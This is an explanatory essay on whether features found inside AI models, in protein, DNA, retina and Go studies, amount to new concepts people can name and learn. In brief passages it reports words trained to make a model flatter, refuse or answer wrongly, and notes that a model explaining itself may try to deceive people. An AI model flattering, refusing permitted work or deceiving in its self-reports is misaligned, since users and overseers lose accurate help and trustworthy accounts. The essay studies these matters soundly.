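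These labels also describe only what activates a feature, not what the feature does. Ronge and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which a feature represents a human concept only if it responds reliably to that concept and changing the feature alters the concept's role in the output. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and use them to influence the model, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

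Hewitt and colleagues use a subscript to mark that a machine's version of sentiment may differ from the human one. The same subscript would suit many features with excellent scores. A feature labelled "unfairness" might match people's judgments on nearly every passage in a test but differ on a small set of cases. Researchers who searched only among unlabelled features would never examine it. To find the difference, they would have to collect the cases where the feature doesn't match its label and check whether those cases have anything in common.

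## When has an unlabelled machine feature turned out to be a discovery?

When nobody can label a feature of a language model, researchers often have nothing outside the model to check it against. In biology and medicine, they can compare a feature with databases of known molecules, measurements of new patients or the result of an experiment. A feature that passes such a check may lead them to a new example of a known concept, a new connection between known concepts, or a new concept. The best-documented cases have produced new examples and new connections, but no confirmed new concept.

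### Known and unknown patterns in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. The autoencoders turned activations of 320 numbers into 10,240 features, which Simon and Zou compared with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records what the parts of each protein are and do.

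The comparison needed a special scoring rule because many features are much narrower than the database's concepts. One feature responds to two fixed positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It never responded outside those domains in the test set, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1 per cent of the amino acids in them. The usual combined score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share found, would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, which raised the score to 1. This rule is reasonable, but a feature can get the name of a whole domain while tracking only a small part of it.

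With a cut-off of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a known concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. For the model's individual neurons, the maximums were 46 matches and 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. This result is more reassuring than the one for random language models, whose label scores often stayed high.

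Even in the best layer, about three-quarters of the features matched nothing in the Swiss-Prot database. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from across the dictionary and predict their responses to other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many features outside the database's categories are therefore coherent, but biologists may already know the concepts they represent. For example, one feature responded to a structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate, but Claude could describe it as a hexapeptide beta helix because biologists had already named the structure.

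The confirmed findings were more modest. One feature responded to a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in some enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. They found a missing label for a protein domain called peptidase S1 in the same way. In both cases InterPro confirmed only that the pattern occurs somewhere in the protein, not that it lies where the feature responded. Another feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody had tested those sites in a laboratory. The confirmed findings were therefore labels missing from one database but present in another, for concepts biologists already had.

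Later studies have produced many more candidates. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, changed the training so that features would respond similarly at nearby amino acids. They found 6,421 features that responded coherently to short stretches of protein, while the main database of such motifs in complex organisms has about 350 entries. One feature matched 17 known motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It responded in 96 per cent of proteins with a known motif at that end but in 39 per cent of randomly chosen proteins, so it wasn't just detecting the end of the chain. The feature groups motifs from different categories in the database, though a biologist could probably describe it fairly well as "something functional at this end".

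Large numbers of candidates can also mislead. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes and await experiments. The researchers found these groups by searching existing records for enzyme-related keywords, not by following unlabelled features. The number therefore measures how much work biologists have left, not how many concepts the model has that they lack.

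There is one reported success backed by experiment. *Behind the Model*, an interview on the blog of the software company Benchling, describes how an atlas built with the protein model ESMC linked TMEM65, a protein of unknown function, to proteins that carry ions across membranes. Experiments have shown that TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium. If the atlas made this link before the experiments, the link was a good prediction, but it put one protein into a category that biochemists already had. Gujral, an author of another study of protein models, told MIT News in 2025 that people could learn new biology from opening up the models once the models were much more powerful.

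*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, a post about models trained on gene activity in individual cells, concludes that the features that matter most are disproportionately unlabelled. Its author switched off each of the 4,065 active features in one layer of a model called Geneformer and recorded how later features changed. Eight of the 20 most connected features matched nothing in the biological databases. That 40 per cent doesn't support the conclusion, because at least 41 per cent of all features in every layer had no match either. The eight are still worth investigating because many later features depend on them. The author says some may represent new biology, while others may only help the model compress its data.

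### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that works on brain disease, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including these fragments, and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Its researchers then used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes what Goodfire, an interpretability company, found when it examined the model.

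Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments.

Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. It started with 2,478 candidate measures of length, seven for each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 that its method selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the Oxford data. With far more candidates than people, some will fit that data by chance, so the most important test is the one Goodfire ran on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher value than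 a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are so wide that a larger test could easily change the order. The classifier scored 0.51 on a dataset of people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't just detect any brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect either the disease or how the samples were collected. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Prima Mente built the model and Goodfire studied it with its own interpretability platform. Larger trials were under way when Goodfire published.

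If the result holds up, Goodfire will have discovered a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's, but not a new concept. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to look for tumours, and Goodfire could label the nine features as soon as it compared them with something biologists knew how to measure.

### Teaching eye doctors what a network saw

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists can't do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features the networks use and teach people to recognise them. They trained a network on retinal photographs and studied it without a sparse autoencoder, by making heat maps of the areas that most affected its answers and using it to alter photographs to look more male or more female. The more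 male versions tended to gain thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

The researchers treated these pictures as a source of ideas, not as an explanation. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes and measured them in 100 new photographs. Nine went on to a second test with 400 more photographs, and five passed. The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations.

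| Difference in men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branches in the blood vessels | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel cover in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

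All the differences shrank, as expected when researchers pick the most striking results from a small sample. The difference in optic disc size did not replicate in the second set, even though its probability of arising by chance in the first was below 1 in 10,000.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the confirmed differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the lesson, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's eye and one woman's, and chose the man's. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6 to 65.9 per cent correct and the others from 52.0 to 66.2 per cent, so the doctors' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. The researchers compare this with an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex. People thought that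 job needed long experience until someone identified the feature to look for and novices learned it quickly.

This is better evidence of learning than the AlphaZero study provided, because there were more participants, they started at chance, and they got no feedback during the tests. It is less clear how much the descriptions taught them, because no group practised without the descriptions, and the practice pairs could have taught them something the descriptions left out. They also learned only a fraction of what can be learned from the photographs. The chance of choosing correctly between a man's photograph and a woman's equals AUROC, so people reached about 0.66. The researchers' own network scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs, but a network trained on about 1.8 million images in an earlier study had reached 0.97. Nobody has yet explained most of that difference. The signs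 that people did learn, such as more branches and a darker ring, needed no new concept and hardly any new vocabulary.

### Unknown to whom?

Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are the right tool for finding such features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two large evaluations with disappointing results. In one, which used 113 classification tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. In the other, which used 500 concepts, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than amplifying the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

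Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that both evaluations began with an already chosen concept. They argue that the tool is much better at suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for. An autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds an activation, which is a serious fault when detecting a known concept but matters less when looking for new ones. Suppose a feature predicts which headlines attract readers, and a language model describes it as "surprise". Researchers can then label the headlines for surprise themselves and test whether surprise predicts readership. Once they have the idea, they no longer need the feature, so its unreliability does little lasting harm.

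This is a good argument for using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a modest sense. They explain in a footnote that an unknown concept is one the researcher could not have named as the answer to the question, so even a familiar concept such as surprise can qualify. They also define concepts through descriptions in ordinary language, so their procedure would probably discard a machine-only concept, or give it the nearest familiar name, when the language model writes the description.

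Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, are explicit that they have only rediscovered known structure. They trained autoencoders on a general-purpose image model and found features for parts of a fish's body, although the training had used no labels for body parts. In another test they looked for traits that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic one another. They took every possible pair of images with one from each subspecies, counted how often a feature was stronger in the first, and scored the feature by

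2 × |share of pairs − 0.5|.

A feature that always separates the two subspecies scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The highest-scoring features included traits that experts already use to tell the subspecies apart. Beattie and colleagues chose known traits because there is no established answer to check a new finding against, and they leave the search for unknown traits to future work. Their test shows that the method can find real traits, but it is less informative about how often the method would give false positives when the traits are unknown.

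### Useful patterns that may still be artefacts

A feature that predicts well is not necessarily a discovery, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner has explained. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) starts from adversarial examples, inputs that people find ordinary or meaningless but that cause a network to give a bizarre answer. Many researchers had treated these examples as plain mistakes. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner reviews evidence that networks may be detecting features in them that are useful for prediction but inscrutable to humans. He argues that science needs a theory of artefacts to deal with such features.

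An artefact can predict very well. If a hospital for severe cases uses a different scanner from a local clinic, a network could learn to recognise the scanner and use it to predict severe disease, and it would be right most of the time. Someone who found this feature might see only a faint, unnamed texture that predicts severe disease well.

Testing on new data catches this only if the data come from a different source. More photographs from the same two scanners would repeat the error. Goodfire's test did well in this respect, because its 25 people came from a cohort that differed in age, method of diagnosis and probably the handling of samples. Delavari and colleagues took all 500 of their test photographs from one hospital in Vancouver, which had also supplied some of the training images. Their results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still reflect some peculiarity of that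 hospital.

Intervening on a feature tests whether the model uses it. In collagen, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and Simon and Zou found features that respond to this pattern. When they increased these features at one glycine and hid the amino acid three places later, the model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. When they increased features that respond to glycine in general, only the prediction at the altered position changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the first set of features to represent a repeating pattern, but the test can't show whether a pattern exists outside the training data, and the network with the scanner feature would also pass it.

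A mechanism would connect the Alzheimer's model's feature to the disease by explaining how the disease changes the way cells cut up their DNA. One clue is that many of the selected measures count fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools in a cell. Goodfire suggests that disease may disturb this packaging and produce shorter pieces, but confirming this would take laboratory experiments. Without a mechanism, a good result on new patients can still justify a larger trial, but it is weaker evidence that the model has captured how the disease works.

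### Will other models find the same thing?

Another way to detect an artefact is to look for the feature in a second model, since accidents of one training run are unlikely to recur in another. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* (2026) compares ESM-2, which learned from protein sequences alone, with ESM-3, which also learned from three-dimensional structures. About 78 per cent of features had a counterpart in the other model, against 14 per cent under random matching. The study of single-cell models likewise found many of the same connections between biological processes in two models with different designs.

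In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation for this kind of agreement, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as models become more capable, they converge on similar representations because they are all modelling the same world. The protein results fit this well, but they are not a very independent test because ESM-2 and ESM-3 belong to the same series and both learned from protein sequences, so they could share errors that come from the data. By contrast, AlphaZero's training runs settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez, even though they all used the same rules and network design.

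The features that the two protein models shared were also much better at identifying functional sites, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.66 for features found in only one. Many of the unshared features are probably artefacts. But people labelled the functional sites, so a feature that tracked something biologists had never noticed would do badly on this test even if every model had it.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models grow, though they accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. One reason they give is that machines are starting to do things that nobody knows how to do. Another is that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can transform a model's answer. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since a machine can outperform people by calculating further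 with the same concepts. The second is doubtful evidence too, because this sensitivity to wording may reflect artefacts of training rather than concepts.

Models could converge with each other without converging with people, so both sides could be right. Capable models might all arrive at a grouping of proteins, or of chess positions, that people don't have. Agreement between models trained on different data would then be some of the best evidence that the grouping was real. It would also make the lack of a human label much more interesting than it is for a feature that appears in one dictionary and vanishes in the next.

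## How can a machine's concept be put into words or taught to people?

Even when several models share a grouping, people can make little use of it until they can refer to it and apply it themselves. A new word would let them refer to it, but they would still have to learn to apply it.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin words for machine concepts, and they compare this to how grandmasters discuss a game. Chess players developed words like "fork" and "pin" over many shared games, and they use them because describing each arrangement of pieces would take far too long. People who want to understand AlphaZero will probably need a similar vocabulary.

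A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues argue that ordinary use pushes words between these extremes, because people stop using words that rarely apply or convey nothing. Explanations of neural networks can also be too specific or too general. A full record of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. The remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to understand, but too vague to predict a move.

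One objection is that people already have all the words they need. They often extend their knowledge by combining familiar words into longer descriptions, so researchers only need a way to translate machine concepts into ordinary language. On this view, people couldn't understand a concept they couldn't describe. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are slow to use and hard to build on, which is the point of their "houseboat" example. This is a good reason to coin words, but existing words might still be enough to convey the concept. Experiments could help settle whether a new word can do anything that a description can't.

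### Teaching a language model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google language model. They kept everything in the model fixed and added a single new word with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word.

Suppose the new word is "blick". The researchers took questions such as "How do I get promoted?" and added "Give me a blick answer". They paired each request with an answer that showed the concept and with the model's usual answer. If e is the embedding of "blick", x is the request and y is the answer that shows the concept, the simplest form of training chooses e to minimise the average of

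−log p(y | x, e),

where p is the probability that the frozen model gives that answer. The researchers got better results from a version that also made the usual answer less likely by comparison. In either version only e changes, so "blick" can come to mean only something that the model was already able to do.

They taught the model seven concepts this way, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested every word on 100 other questions. They measured success as the share of the gap closed:

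(score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training answers − usual score).

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers fell to about two sentences, closing 98 per cent of the gap.

The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. Since a model can easily make up a definition, they checked its answers with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's answer and measured whether the model behaved as it had with the word. Some answers were lists of synonyms. For others, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the model's replies to twelve open questions into a single long description.

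| Concept | New word | Long self-description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The averages slightly overstate how well the descriptions match the words, because a description that overshoots the target raises the average. The clearest example is the description for wrong answers, which scored 127 per cent. It called for replies that were confused or unhelpful, or even a random string of characters. Random characters aren't a correct answer, but someone who asks for a wrong answer usually expects a false one. Plug-in evaluation compares behaviour on only one score, so two instructions with different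 meanings can get similar results.

Gemini may also have contributed to the long descriptions. Gemma answered the questions while the new word was in its prompt, so its replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it, and Gemini could have inferred the meaning from the behaviour itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". That description still closed only 32 per cent of the gap, although anyone could explain the concept in half a dozen words. A model's failure to describe a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept can't be described.

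On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing words are enough. The results for five richer concepts, such as talk of islands, also support this view. On a scale from 0 to 2, the new words averaged 1.79 and written descriptions averaged 1.82. The new words could hardly have scored much higher, since the researchers had used those descriptions to produce the training answers.

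The best evidence for new words comes from a concept that nobody had described. The researchers trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. What these answers have in common depends on Gemini, and people would struggle to describe it. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. For plain short answers, the examples did better, at 92 per cent against 74. The new word therefore helped most where a description was hardest to write, as supporters of new words would expect. However, it was compared with examples, not with somebody's best attempt at a description. The result also concerns what one model can learn from another, and people might be unable to recognise a "likely" answer however many they saw.

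### A synonym that only machines use

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, the list included "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" without using the learned word, and the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini-2.5-Flash had never been trained on the new word, but asking it for "a lack answer" also shortened its replies, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

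Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on a model. Another is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25 per cent of the gap. The researchers themselves judged that people wouldn't understand "lack" this way, but someone asked for a "lack" answer might well guess that something should be missing from it. By the measure in the table, "lack" closed 65 per cent of the gap, less than the 86 per cent closed by the much more natural word "statement".

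Some of the other odd synonyms may reflect the starting point of a new word's embedding as much as its training. The researchers started each new embedding from that of an existing word they considered neutral. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

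"Lack" shows a difference of meaning, but not a new concept. Everyone has the concept of a brief answer, and the researchers had chosen it before they trained anything. Only the word that produces it is different. Similarly, an English speaker who learns that the German word *Gift* means "poison" has learned something about German but nothing new about poison. The agreement between Gemma and Gemini is not very strong evidence of a shared machine language, because both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data.

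False friends of this kind make a model's account of itself less reliable. If a model described one of its concepts as "fair" or "precise", people could accept the description and still misunderstand what the model would do. They would have to test their understanding by predicting its behaviour in new cases.

### Models as teachers

Kim and colleagues propose using that kind of prediction to grade models as teachers. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model teaches people its own concepts over a long conversation. It tracks what the learner knows and finds confusing, and chooses its explanations accordingly. In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" through puzzles of increasing difficulty, while the player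 asks questions.

To grade the teaching, researchers need a way to compute the machine's verdict on an input and an output, such as whether a chess position involves concept 37 or whether the model rates an answer as good. After the lesson, the learner predicts the verdict on new cases, and the grade depends on how often they are right. The study with four grandmasters did not include this kind of test.

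The share of correct predictions can mislead if the concept is rare. If only 5 in 100 positions involve concept 37, a player who always answers "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time without learning anything. A fair test would include equal numbers of positive and negative cases and compare the learner's scores before and after the lesson. When the machine's classifications are unavailable, Kim and colleagues would instead measure results, such as whether the player's rating rises. This is weaker evidence because a player can improve for many reasons.

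The proposal also assumes that the model knows enough about itself to teach. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who use their language fluently but often can't explain its grammar. They hope a learner's questions would help both sides work out the rule, as when a linguist asks a speaker which sentences sound right. They admit that the method depends on cooperation and is a poor choice for a model that may be trying to deceive people. Researchers could make deception harder by altering the model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the results.

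Experiments with real learners are expensive, and they are hard to repeat because every conversation goes differently. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of the learners while developing a method. But as with AlphaZero's computer pupils, a model may easily pick up a machine-only concept that people can't, so the final test would have to use people.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

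Nobody has run such a test on a large scale, but professional Go players have spent a decade studying with programs far better than they are. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one of these programs, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's preferred move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the player's move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. The scores changed fairly little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

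Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence differ from every earlier game on record. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

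Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional games, reports that after AlphaGo players agreed with AI programs much more often in the first 50 moves, but that agreement grew far less later in the game, where imitation is difficult. Shin and colleagues looked for signs of something beyond memorising:

- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
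- Quality rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all earlier records by move 21.
- Players also improved on the move just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
- Novel moves still came earlier when the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the records from before 2016, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new.

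The test using moves that differ from KataGo's is the weakest, because a player may have memorised a move recommended by another program. The replies to unexpected moves are more convincing, because they require a player to judge an unfamiliar position. Together, the results make it likely that players learned something they could apply to new positions, but they don't show whether players learned a new concept or got better at judging when to use concepts they already had.

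The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have interfered with their practice in other ways, but this comparison is still much better evidence of a causal effect than the timing. The same source reports that quality of play began to rise after a free program appeared in early 2017, levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years, and rose considerably more for younger players.

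Players have also adopted some specific ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team on move 37, a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Players had learned to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Silver says that players now consider this reasonable. He also describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own variations, which top professionals now study. Players can adopt a move without knowing the general rule for when it works, so this is consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' remark that nobody has understood the pattern behind move 37.

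The change looks smaller when measured against the whole history of Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 games played by people between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly around 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early twentieth century had invented several. Beheim concludes that the programs' influence on openings was modest and short-lived. However, the analysis mostly tracks the first two moves. It also maps the first 50 moves, but the families on that map correspond largely to the first three, so a new idea on move 20, or a shoulder hit on the fifth line, would hardly show up.

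Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured something closer to a style of thinking. They looked at strategic tension, which is how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate how strongly each point's fate was tied to the others'. Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Two points joined by a link of strength 1 give a value of 1, and so do three separate pairs. Three points all linked to one another at that strength give 2. So the measure rises when the fights on a board become entangled, not simply when there are more of them.

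Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise after 2008, well before AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. Tension falls steadily from beginners to experts, so general improvement doesn't explain the rise. Professionals now play slightly closer to the previous move, and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, than earlier professionals did. The varied programs in computer tournaments do the opposite, so professionals didn't simply copy where programs tend to place their stones.

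Superhuman programs can't explain the rise before 2016, since none existed. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but these were still much weaker than professionals, who would have had little to learn from them. Online play and digital archives of games, which Beheim describes as spreading from the 1990s, seem at least as likely a cause. AlphaGo and its successors may have sped up a change in style that had already begun.

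### Why some machine discoveries last

In an experiment, researchers can give a machine's solutions to some groups and not others, whereas we can't observe how Go would have developed without AlphaGo. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, had 177 people choose paths through small networks in which each step won or lost points. People tend to avoid any path that starts with a large loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The players were arranged in chains of eight, and each person watched the previous player's solution before trying the same network. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was much more willing than people to accept losses.

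In networks where people's usual caution lowered their scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the comparison group. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and the people after that showed no sign of a gain. People copied fewer of the algorithm's moves than of equally successful human moves, although nobody had told them which was which. They seem to have disliked the solutions themselves, because they also copied human solutions less when these involved large losses.

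A larger experiment had a different result. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people and divided them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The other 15 populations were entirely human.

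Players made ten moves through a network and could see only the links leading from their current position. A cautious player who avoided every loss could collect 200 points a move, for a total of at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which opened up links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. The machines practised on 1,000 networks, while people in the first generation practised on six. During training, the machines also found the cautious strategy before the better one.

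From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve four networks, repeated each solution, and then tried the same network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions. No player was given the same network twice as a new problem, so they had to learn the general strategy rather than memorise paths.

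None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted through all the later generations in 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the other 6, it appeared after the machines had gone but then died out. In the second generation, people in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than people in the human-only ones, and in the last generation they scored about 229 more.

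Brinkmann and colleagues classified populations by their best players, so a population could count as keeping the strategy of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later even if many of its members never used it. But many players did understand the strategy. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent of people wrote that they accepted losses deliberately, while almost nobody in the human-only populations did. Players did not see earlier generations' descriptions, so each generation had to work out the idea again from the moves. The concept was already familiar to anyone who has paid for training or planted an orchard, but players learned to apply it where it went against their instincts.

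The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single reason for the different results. In the later one, players could choose whom to learn from, there were three machines instead of one, and a single strategy worked on nearly every network. Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery changes human practice permanently only if it is hard for people to find, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do.

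In their pilot studies, some strategies were so simple that people found them without help, which left the machines with nothing to add. Others required such a long and exact sequence of moves that people couldn't learn them well enough to pass them on. The researchers give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a real example of a system whose discoveries people use without having learned its way of thinking. Go players, by contrast, can acquire some of AlphaGo's judgement by studying its games.

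The advantage also has to be visible, because otherwise people won't know whom to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations in which machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover the best strategy. Hard discoveries spread and lasted when the simulated learners copied the best performer they could see, but adding machines made no lasting difference when they copied someone at random. The network game displayed everyone's scores, and Go has winners and losers, but moral questions have no measure of success that everyone accepts. Even a clear advantage may not be enough reason to adopt a strategy, since people sometimes leave strategies unexplored for ethical reasons.

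## How have people come to have new moral concepts?

People adopt new moral concepts even without an agreed measure of success, sometimes within a few years. Nobody used the word "genocide" before the 1940s, or "sexual harassment" in its present sense before the 1970s, and courts now decide cases about both. Historians know a good deal about who introduced each term, what people could already say without it and who objected.

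### Thin and thick concepts

The English philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished thin moral concepts, such as wrong and good, from thick ones, such as cruelty and courage. Calling an act wrong condemns it without describing what happened, while calling it cruel also tells you that one person made another suffer, and either meant to or didn't care. The examples of new moral concepts in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, are genocide, racism, hate speech and sexual harassment, which are all thick.

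Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation. If cruelty is just a type of behaviour with a condemnation attached, a person who saw nothing bad in cruelty could still learn to pick out the cruel acts. John McDowell doubted this. People call some beatings, jokes and silences cruel, and it may be that only someone who understands why people mind them can see what they have in common. If McDowell is right, a new thick concept may look like an arbitrary grouping to anyone who doesn't share the concern behind it.

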